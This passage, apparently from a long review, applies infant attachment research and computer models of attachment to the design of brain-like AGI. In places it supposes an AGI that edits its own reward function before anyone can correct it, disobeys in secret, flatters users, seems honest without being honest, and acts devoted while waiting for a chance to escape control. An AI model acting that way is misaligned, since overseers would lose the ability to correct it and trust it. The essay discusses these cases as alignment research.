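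Byrnes cites twin research in which family strongly affected which religion people belonged to and which political party they identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were. People seem to adopt a religion or party early and keep it, then find a position within it that suits them. Regional accents last too. He also thinks parents can make unusual possibilities familiar, such as an obscure hobby or a small town that few people have heard of. This doesn't apply to honesty and dishonesty, because everyone has tried both by adulthood and found out which they prefer.

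In people, upbringing seems to have a lasting effect on which group they belong to and a much weaker effect on what they are like. This should worry anyone who hopes an upbringing would make an AGI kind, because an AGI raised in a company could stay loyal to the company longer than it kept the decency its staff had tried to teach it.

Byrnes lists several limits to these findings. The data come mostly from ordinary homes in rich countries, so they reveal little about severe neglect, and the Bucharest trial found that moving children out of institutions changed their attachments a great deal. The findings also reflect existing differences between families, so they can't rule out a large effect from a kind of parenting that hardly anyone practises. Personality questionnaires measure traits such as anxiety and outgoingness rather than what people would refuse to do.

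### An AGI that never stops learning

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to brain-like AGI, which he expects to keep learning after its developers release it, as people do throughout life. On his account, children learn what suits their innate drives around their parents, then around their friends, and later as adults. New jobs, cities and romances lead people to try many ways of living and settle into the ones they like best. As evidence, he cites the fading of parental influence in adulthood and rapid changes in public opinion, such as the American shift on gay marriage. If an AGI learned this way, its behavior after years in the world would depend on its reward function and on the world, and hardly at all on how its developers had raised it.

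The argument is persuasive for an AGI with the wrong drives. An AGI that enjoyed only its developers' praise would presumably drift once it found easier sources of praise, however patiently they had brought it up. The argument is less persuasive as a claim that early experience never matters. A reader of Byrnes's post replied that the range of possible lives is so large that someone who starts in one part of it may never reach the rest, even if nothing prevents them. Byrnes himself accepts exceptions, such as childhood phobias and accents.

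His most important exception is that drift takes time, and an AGI might make irreversible choices before it happens. It might also edit itself, since code is easier to change than a brain. Suppose an AGI six months into its training cares about its developers and realises that this concern could fade. It could alter its own reward function to preserve the concern, and its upbringing would then have a permanent effect. It could also preserve a misunderstanding this way. If it had concluded that caring for people meant keeping them from every risk, it could lock that in before anyone persuaded it otherwise.

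An AGI's upbringing might count for very little or for almost everything, depending on how early it could change itself or act irreversibly. Developers could narrow that range by preventing it from doing either while it was still learning what people were like. They would still have to get its drives right, because those would determine how it drifted afterwards.

### The capacity to refuse

An obedient child and a securely autonomous one may behave identically for years, since most of what parents ask is reasonable. When a parent asks for something wrong, the obedient child does it, but the autonomous one can refuse because it has its own standards and does not expect to lose the relationship over a disagreement. Committed compliance can develop into either obedience or autonomy, depending on whether the child comes to understand the reasons behind what it so eagerly does.

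An AGI with this kind of autonomy would sometimes refuse its creators, which a developer who wanted only a reliable tool might count as a failure. Refusal would be useful if a member of staff told the AGI to falsify a safety report, but dangerous if the AGI's standards were mistaken and it refused to let anyone correct them. Allen's recordings suggest a distinction between open disagreement and hidden disobedience that may help. A teenager who thinks a curfew is unfair can argue against it and still be home by eleven, or can agree politely and climb out of the window. Both teenagers think for themselves, but only the first lets the parents find out what their child thinks and respond. Developers could reasonably want an AGI that refuses to take part in what it thinks is wrong, says so openly, and does not sabotage their attempts to change it. Human children learn something like this while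 their parents can still overrule them. It is harder to say whether an AGI would keep to it after the balance of power had changed.

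## Computer and robot models of infant attachment

Bowlby described attachment as a control system, something engineers routinely build. Since about 2000, researchers have written programs and built robots in which an artificial infant divides its time between exploring and staying near a caregiver. They have to turn the theory into numbers and rules, which makes it easier to see what the theory specifies and what the programmer has to supply.

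### A thermostat for closeness

An example with an invented model and invented numbers shows the basic idea. The infant has a single variable, its need for its mother. The need rises by 1 a minute while they are apart, and when it reaches 5 the infant goes back to her. Contact lowers the need by 4 a minute if the mother is responsive and by 1 a minute if she is not, and the infant sets off again when the need reaches 0.

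Both infants explore for 5 minutes at a time. The infant with the responsive mother then needs 1¼ minutes of contact, so it explores for 5 minutes in every 6¼, or 80 per cent of the time. The other infant needs 5 minutes of contact, so it explores 50 per cent of the time. If need rises at a rate *u* and falls at a rate *d*, the infant explores for *d*/(*u* + *d*) of the time. If the infant returned at a need of 10 instead of 5, every trip and every cuddle would last twice as long, but this share would stay the same.

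Both infants follow the same rule, and the second clings more only because contact lowers its need more slowly. This fits the finding that Minnesota preschoolers with insecure histories were more dependent than those with secure ones. But the example leaves out alarm, which should send an infant back to its mother at once, however low its need. It also leaves out learning, since the infant never comes to expect anything of its mother, and the choice of an attachment figure, since the program specifies who she is. It can't produce an avoidant infant either. Avoidant babies turn away from their mothers, but if contact did nothing to lower this infant's need, it would never let go.

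### Roaming further or staying closer

Petters and Beaudoin (2017), in *Attachment Modelling*, rebuilt Bowlby's control system as a program in which an infant has several competing goals. The models in this line of work include systems for exploring, fear and security. Their main variable is a safe range, the distance from the caregiver within which the infant feels secure. When the infant signals for help, a prompt response widens this range and a late one shrinks it, so the simulated infant learns from how quickly its caregiver responds.

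In *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivators of attachment under active inference* (2018), Cittern, Nolte and colleagues simulated a caregiver who responded only when the infant's signal was strong enough. They found a critical value for this threshold, which determined whether a pair became secure or insecure. A small difference in a mother's readiness to respond could therefore lead to very different relationships.

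Slow responses make this simulated infant stay close, as in the made-up example, so Petters tried two extra mechanisms to produce avoidance. In one, conflict between goals suppresses the security goal, much as an animal torn between fighting and fleeing may start preening. In the other, the infant recalls earlier rejections and decides not to approach. Petters and Beaudoin simulated normal behaviour in the first year and in the Strange Situation, and left disturbed behaviour for future work.

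In 2009 Stevens and Zhang published a model that places the difference between infants in their bodies. The infant's state depends on arousal, linked to noradrenaline, and on calming, linked to the brain's own opioids. The caregiver helps regulate this state, which in turn drives the infant to explore or to seek her. Gagliardi (2022), in *Human attachment as a multi-dimensional control system*, summarises the three patterns that came out of it:

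| Pattern | Sensitivity to calming | Sensitivity to arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Low | Low |
| Avoidant | High | Low |
| Resistant | Low | High |

In the made-up example, a resistant infant's need rises quickly and falls slowly, so it spends most of its time with its mother. An avoidant infant's need rises slowly and falls quickly, so it rarely has to return to her. This account of avoidance is simple but doubtful, because the heart rates of avoidant babies in the Strange Situation suggest that they are hiding distress, and an infant that is hard to upset and easy to calm would have none to hide.

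### Two dots in a room

Gagliardi models a child and its mother as dots moving in a square room. The child's toys are in one corner and things that interest the mother are in the opposite one. The mother can see three times as far as the child and move three times as far in a step. At every step, each dot either moves towards the other or explores.

Most earlier models treated distance from the caregiver as the thing the infant controls, and treated avoidance and resistance as two results of the same kind of poor care. Gagliardi separates them. In his model, avoidance comes from a mother who is emotionally distant, and resistance from one who is often physically unavailable. Each run simulates only one of the two. The drive of an avoidant child at the next step is

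drive = (1 − *v*)*K*/2 + 4(1 − *N*)*S* + 0.49

where *v* is the child's level of avoidance, from 0.1 to 0.9, *K* is the number of steps since the mother last gave care, *N* is the strength of the wish to give care that she signals, and *S* is how emotionally separate from her the child feels. *S* goes up when she spends more of her time exploring. A further function turns the drive into a need that levels off as the drive grows.

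The child also has a target for *S* of 100*v*, so a more avoidant child wants more separation. It approaches its mother when its need is above about 0.75 and it feels more separate than it wants to be. When its need and its felt separation are both low enough, it explores. A resistant child follows similar rules, but the level has the opposite effect, so a higher level strengthens the drive and shortens the distance the child wants to keep.

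As avoidance rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the child went from exploring on just over 10 per cent of steps to almost 95 per cent, and its approaches fell from about half of all steps to none. As resistance rose, the child needed care almost all the time, and the most resistant child chased its mother around her corner of the room. At the other extreme, the mother chased the child, while behaviour at middle levels looked secure.

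Gagliardi takes this as support for treating attachment as having several dimensions. The support is weak because he drew the expected trends from the literature and then wrote equations to follow them. A simulated child with a target separation of 90 is bound to wander off. He sets the levels before each run and holds them fixed, so the model does not show how a child becomes avoidant. He also accepts that the comparison with real babies is only qualitative.

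The average distance between mother and child stayed much the same at all but the lowest levels of resistance, because when the child approached more, the mother approached less. An observer who recorded only distance could not tell which of them was approaching more. This is another reason to doubt Bowlby's early idea that physical nearness is the goal of the attachment system.

### How avoidance can be learned

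Cittern and colleagues show how an infant could learn to stay away from its caregiver. They use active inference, a theory associated with their co-author, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, a brain prefers a limited range of bodily states and chooses actions by how likely they are to bring about those states and how much they will reveal about the world.

The infant in Cittern and colleagues' model is already distressed, and it can approach its mother openly, approach in a guarded way, or keep away. She attends to it with probability *q*. The structure of the payoffs comes from an earlier game-theory model, and the main simulations use the following values, in units of stress relieved.

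| The infant's action | She attends | She ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches openly | 2 | −2 |
| Approaches guardedly | 0.75 | −0.9 |
| Keeps away | 0 | 0 |

The expected relief from an open approach is 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 2. From a guarded approach it is 1.65*q* − 0.9. Either approach also reveals whether the mother is attending this time, whereas keeping away feels the same whatever she does. The information gained by approaching is worth −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), which is greatest when the infant can't guess the answer. Adding the two parts together for a single step gives these scores:

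| Chance that she attends | Open approach | Guarded approach | Keeping away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | **1.93** | 0.91 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.27 | **0.43** | 0 |
| 10% | −1.27 | −0.41 | **0** |

The highest scores correspond to secure, resistant and avoidant behaviour, and infants in the full simulations settled on the same actions. With these payoffs, relief alone would never make a guarded approach the best choice, because an infant whose mother attended 40 per cent of the time would do better to keep away. Resistance arises in this model because information also has value. A resistant infant is in effect finding out whether its mother will help this time, while limiting how much it will hurt if she doesn't.

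The simulated infants did not have to know *q* in advance. Cittern and colleagues ran identical infants for 500 episodes each, starting them with no opinion of their mothers, which made them approach openly at first. The infant with the unresponsive mother found that approaching usually made things worse, went through a short guarded phase and then mostly kept away. Because it rarely approaches, it will be slow to notice if its mother improves, like a baby that rarely cries for help. Researchers could look for the guarded phase in real babies.

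Avoidance in this model depends heavily on the score of 0 for keeping away. If the infant instead scored −0.5 for staying away while distressed, a guarded approach would score higher even with the least responsive mother, and the model would no longer produce an avoidant infant. Nobody has measured this penalty in babies. Cittern and colleagues assume that evolution supplied these preferences. They also assume the infant already knows that its mother can affect its stress and that a guarded approach reduces the effect.

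They then had the mother give signals, such as an inviting voice, that the infant took to mean that comfort was coming. When a mother who attended only 5 per cent of the time often gave this signal falsely, the infant divided its time about equally between keeping away and approaching guardedly. It could not learn to predict her, so it was always worth approaching to find out what she would do. This is a possible route to disorganized behaviour, and mothers of disorganized babies do give more signals of this kind. But Main and Hesse explain disorganization by fear of the parent, which this model does not include.

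### A punishing mother, and babies who calm themselves

*Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) models an infant that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The infant lives on a row of ten cells, with its mother fixed at one end. Moving further from her brings more reward for exploring but also a higher chance of a hazard that distresses it. The penalty for distress grows the longer it lasts, up to a limit. The distress ends if the mother comforts the infant in her cell or if the infant calms down by itself, which has a probability of between 2 and 20 per cent at each step.

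A simulated infant whose mother always comforted it explored, came back when distressed and then left again. One whose mother comforted it only one time in ten waited beside her. One whose mother always punished it stayed away from her when distressed and explored timidly when happy. These differences appeared only in infants that were poor at calming themselves. The others ranged far from the mother however she behaved, probably because calming down alone was quicker than returning to her. An infant with a 10 per cent chance of calming down at each step takes ten steps on average, while going home from the seventh cell and back takes fourteen.

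Zhou and colleagues concluded that care and temperament both matter, which fits the human evidence fairly well. They also found that different combinations of mother and infant produced nearly the same behaviour, so a researcher who saw only the behaviour could not tell what caused it.

Two results show how far this is from a bond. Changing how much the infant valued its mother's comfort and punishment relative to the environment's rewards made little difference to where it went. It seems to have returned to her mainly because she ended its distress and let it explore again. The punished infant also learned to keep its distance from her when distressed, whereas Harlow's infant monkeys kept returning to mothers who attacked them. A program that only adds up rewards and punishments lacks whatever keeps a real infant attached to someone who hurts it.

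### Robots with something like a need for comfort

In 2000 Maxim Likhachev and Ronald Arkin gave a robot what they called a comfort zone. According to Gagliardi, the robot explored an open space but became "uncomfortable" when it was beyond a certain distance from an object. The programmers had chosen the object, which did nothing, rather like Harlow's cloth mother.

Antoine Hiolle, Lola Cañamero and their colleagues replaced the object with a person. Their robot tries to learn about its surroundings, and unfamiliar things raise a variable they call arousal. In his doctoral thesis, Hiolle calculates arousal as an average of the stimulation reaching the robot. The robot explores while arousal is low and seeks comfort from a person when arousal gets too high. The person's attention lowers arousal again.

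Work published in 2012 used a Sony AIBO robot dog that explored a children's play mat. If a person answered its calls, the robot calmed down and went on exploring. If the person ignored it, its arousal had to fall by itself. The person's choice strongly affected what the robot learned about the mat. The team also compared a needy version that called often with an independent one that called rarely. Adults looked after the needy robot more and preferred it. A later version could become more needy or more independent depending on how responsive its carer was.

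These robots respond to real people, which is an advance on models made of dots and grids. The adults' preference for the needy robot is better evidence about the adults than about the robot, because it shows that a very simple signal can set off human caregiving.

Mongile, Tanevska and colleagues (2022), in *Validating a Cortisol-Inspired Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, used the still-face procedure from infant research, in which a mother plays with her baby, goes blank and unresponsive, then plays again. The blank phase raises babies' cortisol, a stress hormone, but less if the mother keeps touching the baby. The researchers wanted the childlike robot iCub to work out a person's attachment style from how interacting with them changed its own artificial cortisol level.

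The researchers designed two attachment profiles for a robot. Touch comforted the anxious profile and its absence caused stress, while constant touch stressed the avoidant one. Six women each acted as the robot's caretaker in two two-minute sessions. In each session they kept a blank face for 20 seconds, touching the robot during that time in one session but not the other. The robot sat still and smiled throughout, while an experimenter described aloud what it would have done, such as stretching its arms out or looking away. Afterwards the researchers fed the recorded touches and expressions into simulations of both profiles.

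The anxious profile had the higher simulated cortisol level when the women went blank without touching the robot, and the avoidant profile had the higher level when they went blank but kept touching it. Mongile and colleagues describe these results as consistent with research on infants, but they had written the two sensitivities into the profiles and had already tuned the program on recorded interactions until it reproduced that research's results. The study shows that a camera and touch sensors can pick up enough from an ordinary person to drive the simulated cortisol level, but it is not evidence that this level works like a baby's stress.

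### What the programmers supply

The models reproduce the balance between approaching and exploring quite well, but they do it in incompatible ways. Depending on the model, an avoidant infant may be easy to soothe, aim to be alone, remember being rejected, or have calculated that approaching isn't worthwhile. Each of these mechanisms produces roughly the right behaviour, so matching the behaviour can't show which is true of babies. In *Beyond Anxiety and Avoidance*, Pomianek (2026) similarly argues that a new model of adult relationships should not get credit for reproducing another simulated pattern. He says it needs variables that researchers can measure repeatedly in people and that predict more than existing scores do.

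The programmers build in most of what needs explaining about attachment, including the infant's need, the penalty for being ignored and the fact that contact helps. Nearly all the models have only one caregiver, so the infant never has to pick her out from others or prefer her to a kind stranger. A partial exception is a robot that Cañamero and colleagues described in 2006, which could form a tie to a specific person. The better models do learn how to behave with an attachment figure who is already there, which corresponds to part of an internal working model.

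None of these artificial infants shows, or could show, any concern for its caregiver. In Cittern and colleagues' model the mother is a probability, and in Zhou and colleagues' she is a fixed rule at the end of a row. Nothing the infant does can help or harm her, and none of its rewards depends on her wellbeing. Gagliardi's mother has a drive to give care, but oddly, in his published equations, that drive weakens as the child signals more need, if nothing else changes.

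The made-up infant at the start of this section would respond similarly to its mother's illness. If she became too weak to comfort it well, contact would reduce its need more slowly, so it would hold on to her for longer.

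## Whether a brain-like AGI could have an attachment system

In the simulations, the programmer tells the artificial infant who its mother is and makes contact with her rewarding. A brain-like AGI would have to learn who its caregivers were, and its builders would have to make that knowledge matter to it. Some writers think builders should attempt this because social drives may be necessary for a human-like mind, while others doubt that anyone knows how to do it.

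### The case for social drives

In 2017 David Jilk and his colleagues discussed AGI that copies the essential computations of human thought, which they called neuromorphic. They considered it appropriate, and crucial to safety, to reason about such a machine as if it were human, although this kind of reasoning usually goes wrong with machines. They suggested that the drives that make people want company may be essential for developing human-like mental abilities, and could also give engineers a way to steer the system towards friendliness. If so, leaving out the social drives would make the machine less capable.

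*Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) offers some support, pointing out that infants with little language can already guess what other people are trying to do and want to help them. It suggests that words may get part of their meaning from such shared goals. Language models have weakened this argument, because they learned to write fluently without a built-in wish for company. But they learned from text by people who had that wish, so their success doesn't show that a mind could reach the same point from its own experience alone.

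Jilk went further in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, a later entry for an essay prize from the philanthropic Future Fund. He thinks no reward formula can capture human interests, so he proposes making the machine human-like throughout and raising and educating it much like a child, in a caring environment.

Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery*, comes closest to proposing attachment itself. He worries that a machine built to model its surroundings might understand physical systems but not be drawn to people. He wants AI researchers to learn about oxytocin, vasopressin, the brain's own opioids and the nucleus accumbens, and to build a computer equivalent of the mammalian social circuits. He would raise the AI like a puppy, whose owner gains its trust early, sets limits, spends a lot of time with it and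 allows it some independence, so that it forms a secure bond. Reser expects there to be little time to form this bond, because the AI will build on whatever it learns first. An AI at that stage would also still need people to run and repair it, which is the closest it would come to an infant's helplessness.

As a fallback, he argues that even a cold, unemotional superintelligent AI would read what people have written, see how they had treated it, and decide whether they were friends or enemies. This may be true, but the system could revise that judgement whenever the evidence changed, whereas a bond is supposed to survive some bad evidence.

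The puppy comparison also leaves out the hardest part, which is creating the drives that make a kind upbringing work. A puppy is born with them because people bred its ancestors over many generations to live with humans.

### What a loving upbringing cannot supply

Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with the same affection they would give a child, and that some of these animals have caused terrible injuries. Affection would have even less effect on something that can't respond to it, such as a rock.

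In a 2008 blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI, argued that children respond to kind parents by growing kind because evolution built in that response, just as it built in the resentment of a child who feels cheated. A machine would have neither response unless someone designed it to. If its only goal were to make paperclips, it would keep that goal even if it were raised kindly. Yudkowsky added that programming a machine to be kind would be easier than programming it to become kind in response to kind parents, so anyone who couldn't do the first couldn't do the second.

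It is hard to dispute that the response must come from somewhere. The claim about which design is easier is more doubtful, because it assumes that engineers could write down what kindness is. If they can't, copying a mechanism that already makes some people kind might be easier, even if the result then depends on how well they raise the machine. Jilk and colleagues had this in mind when they proposed raising the machine in a loving human family only after engineers had worked out the human social drives and installed them.

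Byrnes similarly proposes, as a rough formula, that suitable innate social drives plus suitable life experience produce an AGI with good values. He thinks engineers could remove spite and strengthen compassion because the two depend on separate circuits. However, he expects side effects, and some other pleasant and unpleasant drives may be inseparable.

Byrnes's formula is not guaranteed to work. No AGI will resemble humans in every respect, since it won't grow up in a human body and neuroscientists are unlikely to recover every human social circuit. Its builders therefore couldn't predict its behaviour just by looking at people. They would need to understand how drives and experience combine to make moral intuitions, which in Byrnes's words would take "a whole, yet-to-be-written, textbook".

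Byrnes also doubts that raising an AGI in a family is practical. Computer chips work about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if an AGI were ten thousand times worse than the brain at doing many things at once, it could think a thousand times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, that would take seven months of continuous talk, and a company that skipped the conversation would finish far sooner. Developers could shorten the conversation time by running ten copies, each talking to a different person, and merging what they learned. He also thinks watching people may teach more than interacting with them, so the AGI might learn mostly from videos, which developers can speed up.

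These shortcuts might work for learning how people behave, but they suit attachment badly. In the Glasgow study, babies became attached to people who were sensitive to their signals, and a person in a recording cannot respond to an AGI's signals. If ten copies each grew up with a different carer and were then merged, it is also unclear whom the merged system would be attached to.

### How a drive could find a caregiver

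Suppose a team wants its AGI to value being with Maria, the engineer who looks after it, and plans to write a reward function that goes up when the AGI is with her. The AGI will learn who Maria is from experience, and that knowledge will exist as a pattern of activity among an enormous number of artificial neurons. The pattern will be unlabelled, and it would be different if they trained the AGI again, so the team can't specify in advance which pattern means Maria.

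More learning alone does not solve this, because a learning process needs a signal that indicates when its answer is right. Byrnes calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system come to refer to things outside it. The same difficulty arose in the evolution of a newborn's response to its mother's face.

Byrnes illustrates a possible solution with imprinting in geese, which happens about 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In his sketch, the gosling's brainstem has a crude detector for things that look roughly like a mother, and the learning part of its brain has a dedicated recogniser whose output goes to a fixed place that the built-in part can read. During those few hours, whenever the crude detector fires, the built-in part trains the recogniser to classify whatever the gosling is seeing as its mother. After that, the recogniser stops learning,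 and the built-in part rewards the gosling for being near whatever the recogniser responds to and for planning to get there.

The crude detector only needs to work briefly, as long as the right figure is usually present. This would explain why goslings sometimes imprint on boots and boxes, and it fits Harlow's finding that a piece of cloth could stand in for a monkey's mother. Engineers could copy the design by making sure that Maria was present during the sensitive period. The reward function could then use the recogniser's output without having to interpret anything else the AGI had learned. Byrnes offers this as an exercise, warns that he knows little about geese, and says that human family bonds may have nothing in common with imprinting.

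A reader of Byrnes's post raised the serious objection that a recogniser that stopped learning would gradually stop working. Mothers change their appearance and children grow up, yet people go on loving them. The learner's own concepts change too, and would change especially fast in an AGI. Byrnes replied that the recogniser might update itself whenever it was more than 95 per cent confident that it was seeing the mother. This might keep it tracking her, but with nothing independent to correct it, it might instead drift until it responded to patterns in noise.

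In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes this as a general dilemma for installing gut reactions in an AGI. If the builders keep training the reaction, new technology will eventually create situations where the training signal no longer means what they intended. If they stop, the AGI's understanding will change until the old reaction no longer fits. He finds both options unacceptable and has no solution. In Maria's case, a recogniser that kept learning might learn to accept a good imitation of her voice, while one that stopped might ignore her when she returned with a new job and a new way of working.

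Another of his sketches concerns young children's fear of strangers. The brainstem detects a nearby adult, familiar or not, and triggers fear by default, but predictions from the learning part can override this. A friendly visitor frightens the child at first, but the visit turns out to be pleasant. By a later visit the learning part predicts comfort, and the brainstem stops the fear response. The child comes to treat familiar people differently from strangers without an innate description of either. This avoids the need for a single recogniser, but familiarity is weaker than a bond, and the child could become comfortable with any number of visitors.

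### Sympathy and approval

Neither sketch would make an AGI care how anyone felt. That would require the built-in part to have information about another person's feelings, which are harder to detect than a moving shape.

Byrnes thinks the brain can sense what other people feel with almost no extra work. A person who expects a punch in the stomach cringes because the learning part has come to predict pain. Watching someone else get punched activates a somewhat similar pattern of ideas, which produces a weaker version of that prediction. The built-in part can use the resulting faint cringe, which doesn't come from the person's own body, as a sign of what someone else is feeling. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is fast and involuntary, and it need not lead to kindness, because a cruel person also has to notice that the victim is suffering.

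Byrnes proposes that human brains turn these signals into several kinds of reward. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at a friend's pleasure and distress at a friend's distress, so someone feels better when a friend gets good medical news. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself. Someone who shows a friend a table they built feels proud when the friend is impressed, and may later feel proud just by imagining that reaction. With enemies, the rewards reverse, so an enemy's misery is pleasant and provoking an enemy is fun. He thinks engineers can and should leave these reversed versions out of an AGI.

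To put the other two into an AGI, he lists three things that engineers would have to arrange:

- The AGI needs concepts for human emotions that the reward function can find. It might have emotions of its own and learn to link its concepts to them, as people do. Alternatively, engineers might let it watch people and then search its network for the concepts.
- The AGI has to use these concepts when it thinks about people, which probably means rewarding it for paying attention to them.
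- The concepts have to trigger the rewards. Videos could do this for sympathy, but approval needs live people who respond to the AGI itself.

Byrnes suggests that developers could choose whom the AGI admires by using software that recognises faces in its video feed. He also tends to favour searching the network for emotion concepts, but this brings back the dilemma about when to stop training, and nobody has a detailed enough theory of human emotions to know what to search for.

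Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in a powerful system, because an AGI that wanted only for people to feel good might drug everyone. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, since it leads people to take pride in respecting others' wishes. With Approval Reward, though, an AGI might learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. No one has demonstrated the two rewards working together, which is the only way to show whether they balance.

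### How much of this is attachment

People feel sympathy and approval towards friends and heroes as much as towards parents. Byrnes's proposals leave out much of infant attachment, but he did not set out to reproduce it.

| Feature of attachment | Closest part of Byrnes's proposals | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | The imprinting sketch fixes on one figure, and sympathy and approval are stronger towards people the AGI likes | The imprinting sketch is about geese, and the two rewards would work equally well with a new friend |
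| Distress at separation | The stranger sketch makes unfamiliar adults frightening | Nothing becomes unpleasant because one person is missing |
| Felt security | In the stranger sketch, expecting comfort switches off fear | The comfort removes only the fear of that visitor, and does not help with other alarms or with exploring |

Approval Reward can work even when the other person is absent or imaginary. Byrnes notes that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. An infant could not use an imagined mother in that way, and Harlow's monkeys needed to at least see theirs.

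Attachment lacks concern for the caregiver's welfare. When the made-up infant's mother fell ill, the infant only held on to her for longer, whereas an AGI with Sympathy Reward would want her to recover. For value anchoring, the drives Byrnes concentrates on look more useful than a faithful copy of the infant's.

Engineers might still add the missing features, using what the bonding circuits seem to supply as a guide. A distress signal could build up while a recognised person was away and fall on reunion, as the activity of the isolation neurons does in mice. The signal's timing would have to suit the AGI's speed of thought. If an AGI thought a thousand times faster than people, as Byrnes considers possible, a carer who took two seconds to answer would keep it waiting for what felt like half an hour, and a carer who slept for eight hours would be gone for 11 months of the AGI's experience.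 Even a devoted developer would seem like an unresponsive parent. If engineers anticipated this problem, they could slow the AGI down while it was young or make its distress depend on human time.

The builders of a brain-like AGI would also have to decide what should alarm it. Infants seek their mothers because they are weak, and illness or a strange dog could kill them. An AGI with backup copies is not vulnerable in that way. Its builders could give it an artificial fear of being alone, but then they would be creating distress to relieve it.

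### Building the drives in

The most direct of three ways a machine might come to seek out its creators is for people to design its drives. Byrnes has made the most detailed proposals for doing this, though he is not confident in them. His current favourite plan is an AGI that enjoys finding out the truth and telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it, with social drives in a supporting role. He says he expects this plan to fail.

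Engineers could try to evolve the drives instead of designing them. *Interactive embodied evolution for socially adept Artificial General Creatures* (2024) proposes robots that evolve partly through interaction with people and form social and emotional connections with them. Engineers would then not need to understand the circuits. But selection would favour whatever made people respond, and the adults who preferred Hiolle and Cañamero's needier robot dog showed that simple behaviour can be enough. The creatures might become very good at getting people attached to them without becoming attached to anyone.

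One of Jilk's co-authors on the 2017 paper no longer thinks its approach is adequate, for two reasons. A human-like AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are so difficult to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, people behave well largely because of the society around them, which would not constrain an AGI. The co-author attributes genocide and slavery partly to psychopathic leaders, but also to ordinary people with normal social instincts who acted out of self-interest, gave in to peer pressure, and persuaded themselves that the victims deserved it.

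The first reason is a forecast about research, and Byrnes shares the worry. The relevant cells lie deep in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where they are hard to study, and far more scientists work on the cortex. If that continues, engineers may be able to copy human intelligence well before they can copy human sociability. Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out sociability first. The second reason would hold even if they succeeded, because it concerns how social instincts work in humans, and a more accurate copy would reproduce the problem. Editing the copy might avoid this, but engineers would have to remove people's talent for excusing themselves, which may not be a separate part.

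### Learning it from text

A language model has no innate drive for company, but it has read many accounts of parents and children. A July 2026 essay, which its author wrote in extended collaboration with two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers could use those accounts to give a model a secure base. A baby's bond is physical at first and depends more on language as the child grows, so the essay suggests that a model with only language could start at that later stage.

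The proposed training has four steps. First, the model learns to predict text and receives a correction for every error, which the proposal compares to a caregiver answering a cry. Developers then give it a character before the usual training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so that it learns everything afterwards as that character. Next, the model trains on examples of what psychologists call rupture and repair, in which the character breaks one of its own values, somebody explains what went wrong and why it matters, and the relationship continues. Finally, developers test whether the model's values last under pressure in unfamiliar situations.

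The author cites some evidence for the timing. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models generalised differently from later training when they had first read documents about their intended values. The author also cites Anthropic's finding that teaching a model why some actions are better than others can improve its behaviour more than examples of good behaviour alone. Neither result involves a relationship, and the author accepts that the claims about repair and testing are new.

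To test them, the author preregistered an experiment on 10 July 2026, committing to its design in public before running it. The experiment compares the developmental sequence with training on similar material that also includes reasons but isn't in developmental order, to see which model keeps its values better under pressure. The essay gives no results, and the author does not seem to have published any since. If the sequence worked better, that would be useful evidence about how to order training data, but it would not show that the model had formed a bond, because a good curriculum could produce the same advantage.

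The comparison of training corrections to a caregiver's responses is the weakest part of the argument. The training program corrects every prediction in the same way, whatever state the model is in. The speed of a caregiver's response was also a poor predictor of security in babies. People gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with them, which is a simpler explanation for models' habit of flattering users than the essay's interpretation that models have never learned they can survive a disagreement.

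The essay also rules out attachment in the strict sense. Its author thinks a bond with one particular person would distort the model's dealings with everyone else, and wants the model to absorb only the general pattern of a secure relationship. This would resemble a secure adult's working model without the parent who gave rise to it. It might make an assistant steadier and more honest, but it would not meet Ainsworth's criteria, which require a figure to whom the individual turns. Khan and Blagrove cite a 2026 paper by Lee on conversational AI whose subtitle makes the same distinction between "functional resemblance" and an organised attachment system.

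A model that learned from text might still write convincingly about missing its creators. People have written a great deal about missing someone, and a system that predicts text will produce similar writing when the context fits.

### Needing the creators for something else

An AGI might also seek out its creators without any social drive or any imitation of one. Whatever it wanted, it would have reason to keep on good terms with the people who controlled its hardware, repaired its faults and decided whether to keep it running. It might ask for their help when something went wrong, prefer them to new staff who understood it less, and object when the company moved them to another project. Any capable planner could work this out, so nobody would have to design the behaviour.

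This resembles the tie in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, where the mother was mainly a means of getting back to exploring. It also resembles what the old drive theorists thought babies felt, except that the AGI would need electricity instead of milk. Harlow's experiments with monkeys refuted that account for infants, but no comparable result exists for an AGI, which might not behave as the monkeys did.

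A child does not give up its mother for a more efficient carer, but an AGI that valued its developers only as a means to its goals would have no reason to keep them once another company offered better terms. Until then, the relationship could look very good. Byrnes warns that an AGI held back only by the fear of getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan. While its developers controlled its power supply, it would have strong reason to act like a devoted child.

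## How to tell attachment from its imitation in a machine

An AGI could behave like an attached child even if it needed its developers only for electricity and repairs, or had only read about how attached children behave. To distinguish these cases from real attachment, researchers would need strict criteria and a test that an unattached AGI would be likely to fail.

### Six criteria

Ainsworth, in *Attachments Beyond Infancy*, a paper from 1989, explained what makes a tie an affectional bond. Khan and Blagrove set out her account as five criteria:

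1. The tie lasts.
2. It is to one particular individual, whom nobody else can replace.
3. It matters emotionally.
4. The individual wants to stay close to the other, or in contact.
5. Involuntary separation causes distress.

The sixth criterion, getting security from the other individual, makes the bond an attachment. Ainsworth saw that this would exclude insecure children, so she relaxed it to seeking a closeness that would bring security if found. An AGI that kept returning to its developer and never settled could therefore still be attached.

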